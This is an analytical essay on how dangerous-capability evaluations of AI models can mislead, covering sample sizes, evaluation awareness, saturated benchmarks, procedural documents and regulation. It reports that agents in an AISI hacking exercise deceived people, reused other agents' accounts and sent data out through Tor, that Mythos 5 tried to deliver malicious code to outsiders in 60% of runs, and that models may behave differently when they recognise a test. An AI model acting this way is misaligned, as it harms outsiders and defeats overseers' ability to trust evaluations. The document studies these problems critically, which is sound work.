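Small samples also hide rare behaviour. In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the limits of the exercise in only one of 35 runs, so a smaller test could easily have missed it.

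The 3/n limit can be too low because attempts are often not independent. After the incident, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether models would attack outsiders during a hacking challenge, and Järviniemi and colleagues ran each one three times. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these 300 runs, which gives a limit of 1%. If the three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 300 runs would amount to only 100 independent results, and the limit would be 3%. At the extreme, if a single bug makes every attempt fail, a thousand failures provide no more evidence about the model than one.

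Process evidence can fully reveal a small sample, since anyone who knows the number of attempts can work out the limit. Benchmark developers often leave out this kind of analysis. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the benchmarks in one large review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But knowing the limit doesn't lower it; testers have to make more attempts to do that.

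Testing the steps of an attack separately takes fewer trials than testing the whole attack, but it is a less valid test. If an attack has five steps and the model succeeds at each one 20% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a success rate of 0.03% for the whole attack. Establishing an upper limit that low by testing the whole attack would take about 9,400 attempts, all of them failures. However, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers AI systems that test computer security, finds that performance on individual steps doesn't reliably predict success at a full attack.

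### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort a result in either direction. A model may deliberately underperform on a capability test. It may also behave better than it otherwise would because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes while reasoning, asking it afterwards, or examining its internal activity. The 2025 figures in the table come from the background section of a benchmark paper, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

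| Model | What researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Reasoned about evaluations during tests for scheming | Up to one-third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Stated that it was in a test | Rose from 20% to 80% over training |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Suspected a test of alignment while working on AISI's scenarios | 2% |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Identified the same scenarios as a test of alignment when asked afterwards | 45% |
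| Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made | 43% of audit transcripts |

These rates aren't comparable, as the two for Mythos 5 show. To compare models consistently, Li and colleagues asked 12 of them to tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family. The experiment measures how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they notice them without prompting or whether they act on it.

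In October 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs across 100 scenarios, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and keeps to its limits, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests.

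The difficulty is partly arithmetical. If r is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, then:

observed attack rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Testers observe the overall attack rate on the left side, but a reader who wants to know about real use needs the last rate on the right, which covers only the tests the model doesn't recognise. The observed rate for Mythos 5.1 is 0.3%. Suppose that it never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the tests, its attack rate in the other half would be 0.6%. If it recognised 99.5% of them, its rate in the rest would be 60%, the same as the overall rate for Mythos 5.

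Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would not establish whether recognising the test stops it from attacking. A model can recognise a test without writing that down. It may also notice tests mainly in the less realistic scenarios, which could differ in other ways that affect whether it attacks. And a model that has learned to think carefully about its situation might both notice the test and decline to attack, without the first causing the second.

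XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. AISI's published position is more cautious. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, but it doesn't attribute the improvement to awareness either.

A low attack rate can also result from practical obstacles. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty in carrying out the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A score of zero is therefore less reassuring for GPT-5.5, because the obstacles might be smaller elsewhere.

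A model's awareness that it is being tested may often make little difference to its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests under different conditions, and another in which stated awareness had limited effect on behaviour. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which makes awareness a smaller problem for inability arguments than for arguments that a model will behave well. But these findings don't show how much awareness will affect a particular new model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

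A transcript can reveal that a model was aware of being tested if the model said so, but the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware. Good procedure also can't correct a score for this awareness after the fact. A useful new experiment would change only the signs of a test. Testers could randomly assign realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, then compare the results. If the model behaved differently, they would have an estimate of the effect. If it behaved the same, they would still need to check that it had found the realistic version convincing. Testers with access to a model's internal activity can also alter its representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. cheema complains that, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported how often awareness shaped a choice, but not the direction or size of its effect on behaviour.

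### Threats that nobody imagined

An inability argument starts from a list of ways in which a model could cause harm, so it doesn't cover any that the list leaves out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Barnett and Thiergart add that models learn from different material than people do. A language model also trained on genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological threat that no human expert had considered.

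The July incident surprised experienced testers at AISI, which wrote that the agents' activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people because such instructions had not seemed necessary. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left. The challenge's score recorded only whether an agent had found the flag, so it would not have revealed any of this. AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

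If process evidence shows that a developer consulted more kinds of experts and searched past incidents, the developer probably overlooked fewer threats. But no record can list threats that nobody thought of, so process evidence can't show which ones were missed.

A method that ecologists use to count animals may also help estimate how many threats have been missed. Suppose two teams list threats separately. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it probably found about half of all threats, which implies a total of 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because a threat that is hard for one team to imagine is probably hard for the other too.

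Finding a threat nobody has imagined requires open-ended measurements, such as reading transcripts for anything strange and watching what models do in use. Anthropic searched its records after four incidents in which its models mistakenly had access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second scan, by Claude, found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The search was thorough for one type of problem, but because it started from signs of internet access, it was unlikely to discover a different type of threat.

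Once someone has seen a new threat, testers can write a test for it, as AISI did with its 100 scenarios. A low score on that test supports a claim only about that threat.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test supports an inability argument only as long as models fail it. Basckeira reports in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* that, as of April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level flag-finding tasks. About a year later, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the title describes as completing network attacks. The Virology Capabilities Test and most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy also no longer support inability arguments. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models outgrow new benchmarks year after year.

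Tests can also become less useful when their questions leak into training data and models recall the answers. This inflates scores, so a high score is weaker evidence of a dangerous ability. Leakage does little to weaken an argument that a model lacks the ability, because a model that fails even after seeing the answers is more likely to lack it.

A model that passes may still be harmless, since a proxy task is usually easier than the real activity, but the developer can no longer use the test to show this. Dated records of scores can reveal that a test is becoming less useful, and keeping the questions private can slow their leak into training data, but neither can make a passing score evidence that the model is unable to do the real activity.

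The developer can look for a harder test, but it may not have one ready. Many companies' policies rely on a safety buffer: they expect models to pass an easier warning test well before gaining the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this gap may be smaller than expected, or that models may gain both abilities at once. A developer that waits for models to pass the easier test before building a harder one could then release a dangerous model before the harder test is ready.

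If no harder test exists, the developer has to assume that the model has the capability and argue that its safeguards will prevent harm, as Anthropic did for its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It then has to measure how often determined people can get past the filters, how quickly it notices when they do, and whether the model itself refuses harmful requests.

The earlier faults also apply here. If a red team fails to break a filter in 300 independent attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is again 1%, and attackers can again retry. The limit also applies only to the methods the red team used, but attackers can learn from each failure and change their approach. If the developer relies partly on the model's own refusals, evaluation awareness matters more than before, because the argument now depends on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

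## When documents about procedure take the place of measurement

Once its model passes a test, a developer can no longer cite a low score, but it can still describe how carefully it tested. That description may be true, and it misleads only if readers take it as evidence of what the model can do. Readers can easily make this mistake, because a few small edits can turn a claim about a model into a claim about how it was tested.

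### From the model to the policy

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The table shows how that claim can weaken. The last column uses the earlier Bayesian example, in which 30% of models are dangerous and the reader doesn't know how well the testers did their work.

| Claim | Evidence that satisfies it | Could it be true of a dangerous model? | Probability of danger if the claim is true |
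|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability. | Low scores, and good reasons to think that a capable model would have scored higher | No | 0% |
| Our evaluation found no such capability. | Low scores | Yes, if the evaluation missed it | 13.6% |
| We evaluated the model under our policy. | Test logs, dates and signatures | Yes, whatever the scores | 30% |
| We have an evaluation policy. | The policy | Yes, whatever the model | 30% |

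When a company replaces "our evaluation found no such capability" with "we evaluated the model under our policy", it no longer reports a result. Test logs prove the second statement equally well whether the model scored 2% or 98%. If the company claims only that it has a policy, the claim is no longer about the model at all, since a company can adopt a policy before it has trained anything.

Documents about procedure can replace measurement without any dishonesty, because claims about procedure are easier to prove than claims about a model's abilities. A company can't be certain that its model lacks an ability, but it can be certain that it ran a test in March, and an auditor can confirm this from the logs. If a careful lawyer removed every sentence the company couldn't prove, only the description of its policy might remain.

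Anthropic and OpenAI both release models that cross some of their thresholds, with extra safeguards, so a statement that either company followed its policy doesn't show whether a released model crossed a threshold. If a policy banned the release of any model above a fixed score, readers could infer from a release that the model had not exceeded that score.

### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

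In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies usually published results, many of which looked strong, but rarely explained why those results indicated safety.

| Model and hazard | Published result | Company's conclusion | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Matched or beat experts on three of four tests and did well on the other | On the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, but not there yet | How OpenAI drew the line |
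| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, CBRN | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Does not yet consistently help with the key stages | How people score on the tests |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, cyberattacks | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges | Does not succeed sufficiently | What score would be sufficient |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cyberattacks | "Generally higher performance" than its predecessor on three simulated networks | No dangerous capability | The scores, and why they rule out danger |

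Anthropic also argued repeatedly that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That was weak reassurance about biological weapons, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a somewhat weaker model might be too. When discussing an earlier model, Anthropic had said it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on this test, without repeating the warning.

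Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version, which exceeded Anthropic's score for it by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers also far outdid Meta's result on one set of its cyber tests, apparently the memory-error test described in the previous section. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta's test couldn't support that conclusion.

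Stein-Perlman calls the elicitation examples "cherry-picked", because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that these faults occurred, but not how often. A commenter on a second copy of the post defends the high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. This is plausible, especially given how little AI helped novices in the randomised laboratory trial. But a company that relied on this argument needed to state it so that biologists could challenge it.

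In most of these cases, the companies had still reported measurements. They showed that a test produced certain scores and then asserted that the model was safe, without explaining why the scores supported that claim. Their reports did not contain too much procedural detail either. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a way to report the context of evaluations, found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type of access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three companies' reports with the STREAM standard and found that they described elicitation conditions poorly.

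### What the late-2026 documents explain

Several of these faults are smaller in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic states which score it considers notable on each automated test of known biological weapons, compares the model with human experts on the virology test, and lists the weaknesses that kept the model below the higher threshold, CB-2, so a biologist can disagree with a specific step.

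It is still unclear what outcome would have put the model over CB-2. Mowshowitz calls such judgements "a function of vibes", but accepts that they usually lead to good decisions. It is easier to dispute whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because one of the conditions is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used that estimate to argue that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. If the threshold had not included a number, critics would have had only their own impressions to set against the company's.

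Anthropic still argues by comparing models, but the comparison can be sounder than it was in 2025. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This time, unlike with Opus 4, Anthropic had judged the stronger model to be below the threshold. If that judgement was right and the tests rank the two models correctly, the conclusion about Sonnet 5 follows.

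Elicitation remains harder to judge. In one of the tests relevant to CB-2, Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences within a limit of one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while the human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The prices it gives suggest a wider gap, since two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750 and a million tokens cost $50. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with the budget, or justify the current one. They could at least identify the problem because Anthropic disclosed the limit.

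The clearest change is that companies now publish some unfavourable conclusions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections as a result. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
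- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

This is evidence that evaluation results significantly affect companies' safeguards or release decisions in practice, which another comment on the 2025 critique, apparently by Stein-Perlman, had doubted. It is weaker evidence that a company would publish a result that stopped a release, because OpenAI could still release Astra after reporting that the model had crossed the threshold.

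Anthropic's Risk Reports have improved less than its system cards. As METR's reviews showed, the February 2026 argument about automated research depended mainly on a staff survey with poorly chosen answer options, and Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In this area, readers now get more of the argument and fewer of the measurements than they did from the 2025 reports, which often gave scores without an argument.

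### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's rules put more weight on testing than the American state laws do. Companies can follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial summary, covers its main commitments, and an appendix to the code adds detail on evaluations. A company that signs accepts four duties that bear on the quality of its evidence:

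- Its evaluations must be rigorous. They have to match the state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. The appendix asks for results that are valid inside and outside the test, and that others can reproduce.
- Its evaluation teams must be qualified, combining technical skill with knowledge of the hazard, and must have enough access, time and resources.
- Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the latter case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
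- It must send the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, a report before release. The report includes the evaluation results, the reasons for accepting the risk, and random samples of what the model produced in the tests.

The code also addresses the missing explanations of 2025. A company has to define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and leave a safety margin for underelicitation. The AI Office gets the full report, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A regulator may therefore know which score would have changed a decision even when outside readers don't.

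The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A draft regulation from March would let it test models itself, with access to the weights and the same access as the company's own employees. It could also make a company switch off any logging that might reveal what the testers were doing. With its own measurements, the Commission would depend less on the company's account. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but objects that the draft contains no duty to publish the outcome. If the outcome were not published, a statement that the Commission had tested a model would have the same weakness as a statement that a cleared agency had.

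### What a management certificate and the state laws require

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate means that an auditor examined the organisation's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes. The certificate contains no model scores, and an organisation can earn one without building a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, and that such standards largely predate frontier AI.

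Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Four months later, it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make a weapon. This was no reason to withdraw the certificate. If anything, it showed that a well-run management system had worked, because the problem reached people who could respond. But the certificate was not evidence that Anthropic's models were harmless.

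Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

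New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law on what developers must publish and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a condition on the model itself that no document could have satisfied. The governor's amendments removed the ban.

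The table marks which of these duties a developer could discharge with a document alone.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Is a document enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Yes, although SB 53 separately requires the developer to follow it |
| Keep records of safety work for ten years | EU code | Yes |
| Run an AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | No, because auditors check what staff do, but nobody has to test a frontier model |
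| Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results | SB 53, RAISE Act | No, but the developer's own framework determines how demanding the assessment is |
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | EU code | No |
| Have independent evaluators test the model | EU code | No, unless an exemption applies |

The state laws require a developer to meet a standard that it largely sets itself. A company with a vague framework can comply more easily than one that has committed to a demanding test, so the laws may discourage precision. The EU code reduces this problem by referring to the state of the art, which no single company controls. But none of these rules sets a maximum score for a model, and *Audit Cards* found in 2025 that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

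### Nimrod and other warnings from safety engineering

Safety engineers have seen documents replace the examination of a dangerous system. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. The Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

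BAE Systems presented the work as complete when over 40% of the hazards were still "open" and over 30% were "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. All the documents the procedure required existed, including an independent sign-off, but the hazard analysis was incomplete.

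The Nimrod is a single example, and investigators examined its safety case because the aircraft crashed. Accident inquiries seldom study safety cases that worked. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, and that the main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and practitioners' own accounts. Most safety activities lack such evidence too, so the useful comparison is with whatever else engineers could have done with the time and money. The Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail in this way, but not that a different kind of document would have done better.

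Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named this problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017) and illustrated it with historical examples. An activity has probative value if it can change what people believe about a system's safety. Probative blindness occurs when an activity makes people more confident even though it could not have revealed a problem. A review that always ends in approval could have this effect, however many hours the reviewers spend on it.

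In the earlier Bayesian example, a low score lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 13.6%, while a high score raises it to 85%. Low scores occur 77% of the time and high scores 23%, so the weighted average of the two probabilities is 30%, the same as before the test. The average equals the starting probability for any test, so if a low score would be reassuring, a high score has to be a warning, and a developer that would have cited the low score can't dismiss the high one as uninformative.

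However, a passed test may be only a weak warning. Anthropic called its automated tests for CB-2 "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Suppose that every model above the threshold passes such a test, but so do 80% of the models below it. A failure would rule out the capability, but if the probability that a model is above the threshold were 30% before the test, a pass would raise it only to 35%. Anthropic's description is therefore coherent, but it means that the expert panel has to raise any alarm.

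A third warning concerns arguments based entirely on process. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez observe in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that such arguments can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient. For example, a team might miss some design faults in software because it wasn't trained in the method it used to check for them.

Their remedy is a program that compares a description of the development process with the requirements of a standard. If the standard requires a designer with certain skills and the description doesn't mention them, the program reports a gap. Engineers fill or justify the gap, and a second program then generates the safety argument. The researchers illustrate the method with a European space standard and the plan for software that controls a spacecraft's orientation and orbit.

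The program solves a real but narrow problem. The "key evidence" it checks for is itself process evidence, such as a record of staff competence, so a plan could pass every check before anyone had measured how the finished software behaves. Ul Muram and colleagues hold that the resulting argument justifies greater confidence in the system's safety. That is reasonable if the standard leads engineers to do the right work, but the program can't check whether it does. An equivalent program for AI evaluations could approve a developer's file that named the testers, listed their qualifications and recorded a review but contained no scores.

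### What records can do that tests cannot

Documents are still useful. Records help outsiders trace errors. If a company changes a published result without noting it, readers are left with two versions and no explanation. In September, OpenAI (2026) added a dated note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and now gave the model's results on the new versions. Anthropic keeps a similar log of corrections. Records also help expose fraud. A prosecutor who suspects a developer of lying about catastrophic risk needs a definite public statement to compare with the company's internal files, and SB 53 requires developers to publish one.

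Some important facts about an evaluation can only be documented, not measured. No test of a model can reveal whether the evaluator owned shares in the developer, whether the developer chose its threshold before or after it saw the score, or how many failed methods the testers left out of their report. If nobody recorded these facts at the time, an outsider may never establish them.

Governments can also enforce rules on procedure before researchers have settled how to measure the danger. A regulator can establish within days that a company failed to publish a framework, but a limit on capability would need a test that experts accept, and tests go out of date quickly. A law against models that outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test would have banned o3 in 2025, when nobody knew whether such a score meant that a novice using the model could succeed in a laboratory. The later laboratory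 trial suggests that such a score often didn't mean this.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the money and effort that an organisation has for safety "safety energy", a term they take from earlier work. When specialists spend hours on documents, they have less time for testing. The most valuable procedural rules are therefore those that require measurements to be disclosed. A duty to publish results, whatever they are, is as easy to enforce as a duty to publish a policy, and it gives readers information that depends on the model. The EU code similarly requires random samples of test output, although these go to the regulator.

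### Would the document read differently if the model were dangerous?

A reader without technical training can tell the two kinds of document apart by taking a sentence the developer relies on and asking how it would have to read if the model had the dangerous capability but the company, its staff and its procedures were the same. The table applies this test to four statements in the Mythos 5.1 card.

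| Statement | If the model were dangerous |
|---|---|
| Anthropic regularly tests its models against its thresholds and publishes the findings. | The same |
| External evaluators tested different versions of the model. | The same |
| The model met all five DNA screening criteria for one pathogen in ten. | Probably a higher number |
| Biology experts who had tested both models rated this one no higher than Mythos 5. | Probably a higher rating, if they could recognise the ability |

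The word "probably" is needed because an evaluation can miss a capability. In the Bayesian example with good process evidence, the miss rate is 15%, so the sentence that reports the score would change for only 85% of dangerous models. The two sentences about procedure, if detailed enough, can help a reader judge how likely the score was to change.

As with the cleared agencies, the reader also has to ask whether the developer would have published the changed sentence. Publication is more likely if the developer has a legal duty to publish or a record of publishing unwelcome results, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra is Critical.

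Readers can ask the same question of a whole document. A certificate, a policy or a list of evaluators may contain nothing that would change. Such a document can still support a score published elsewhere, but a reader who has only that document should leave the estimate at 30%.
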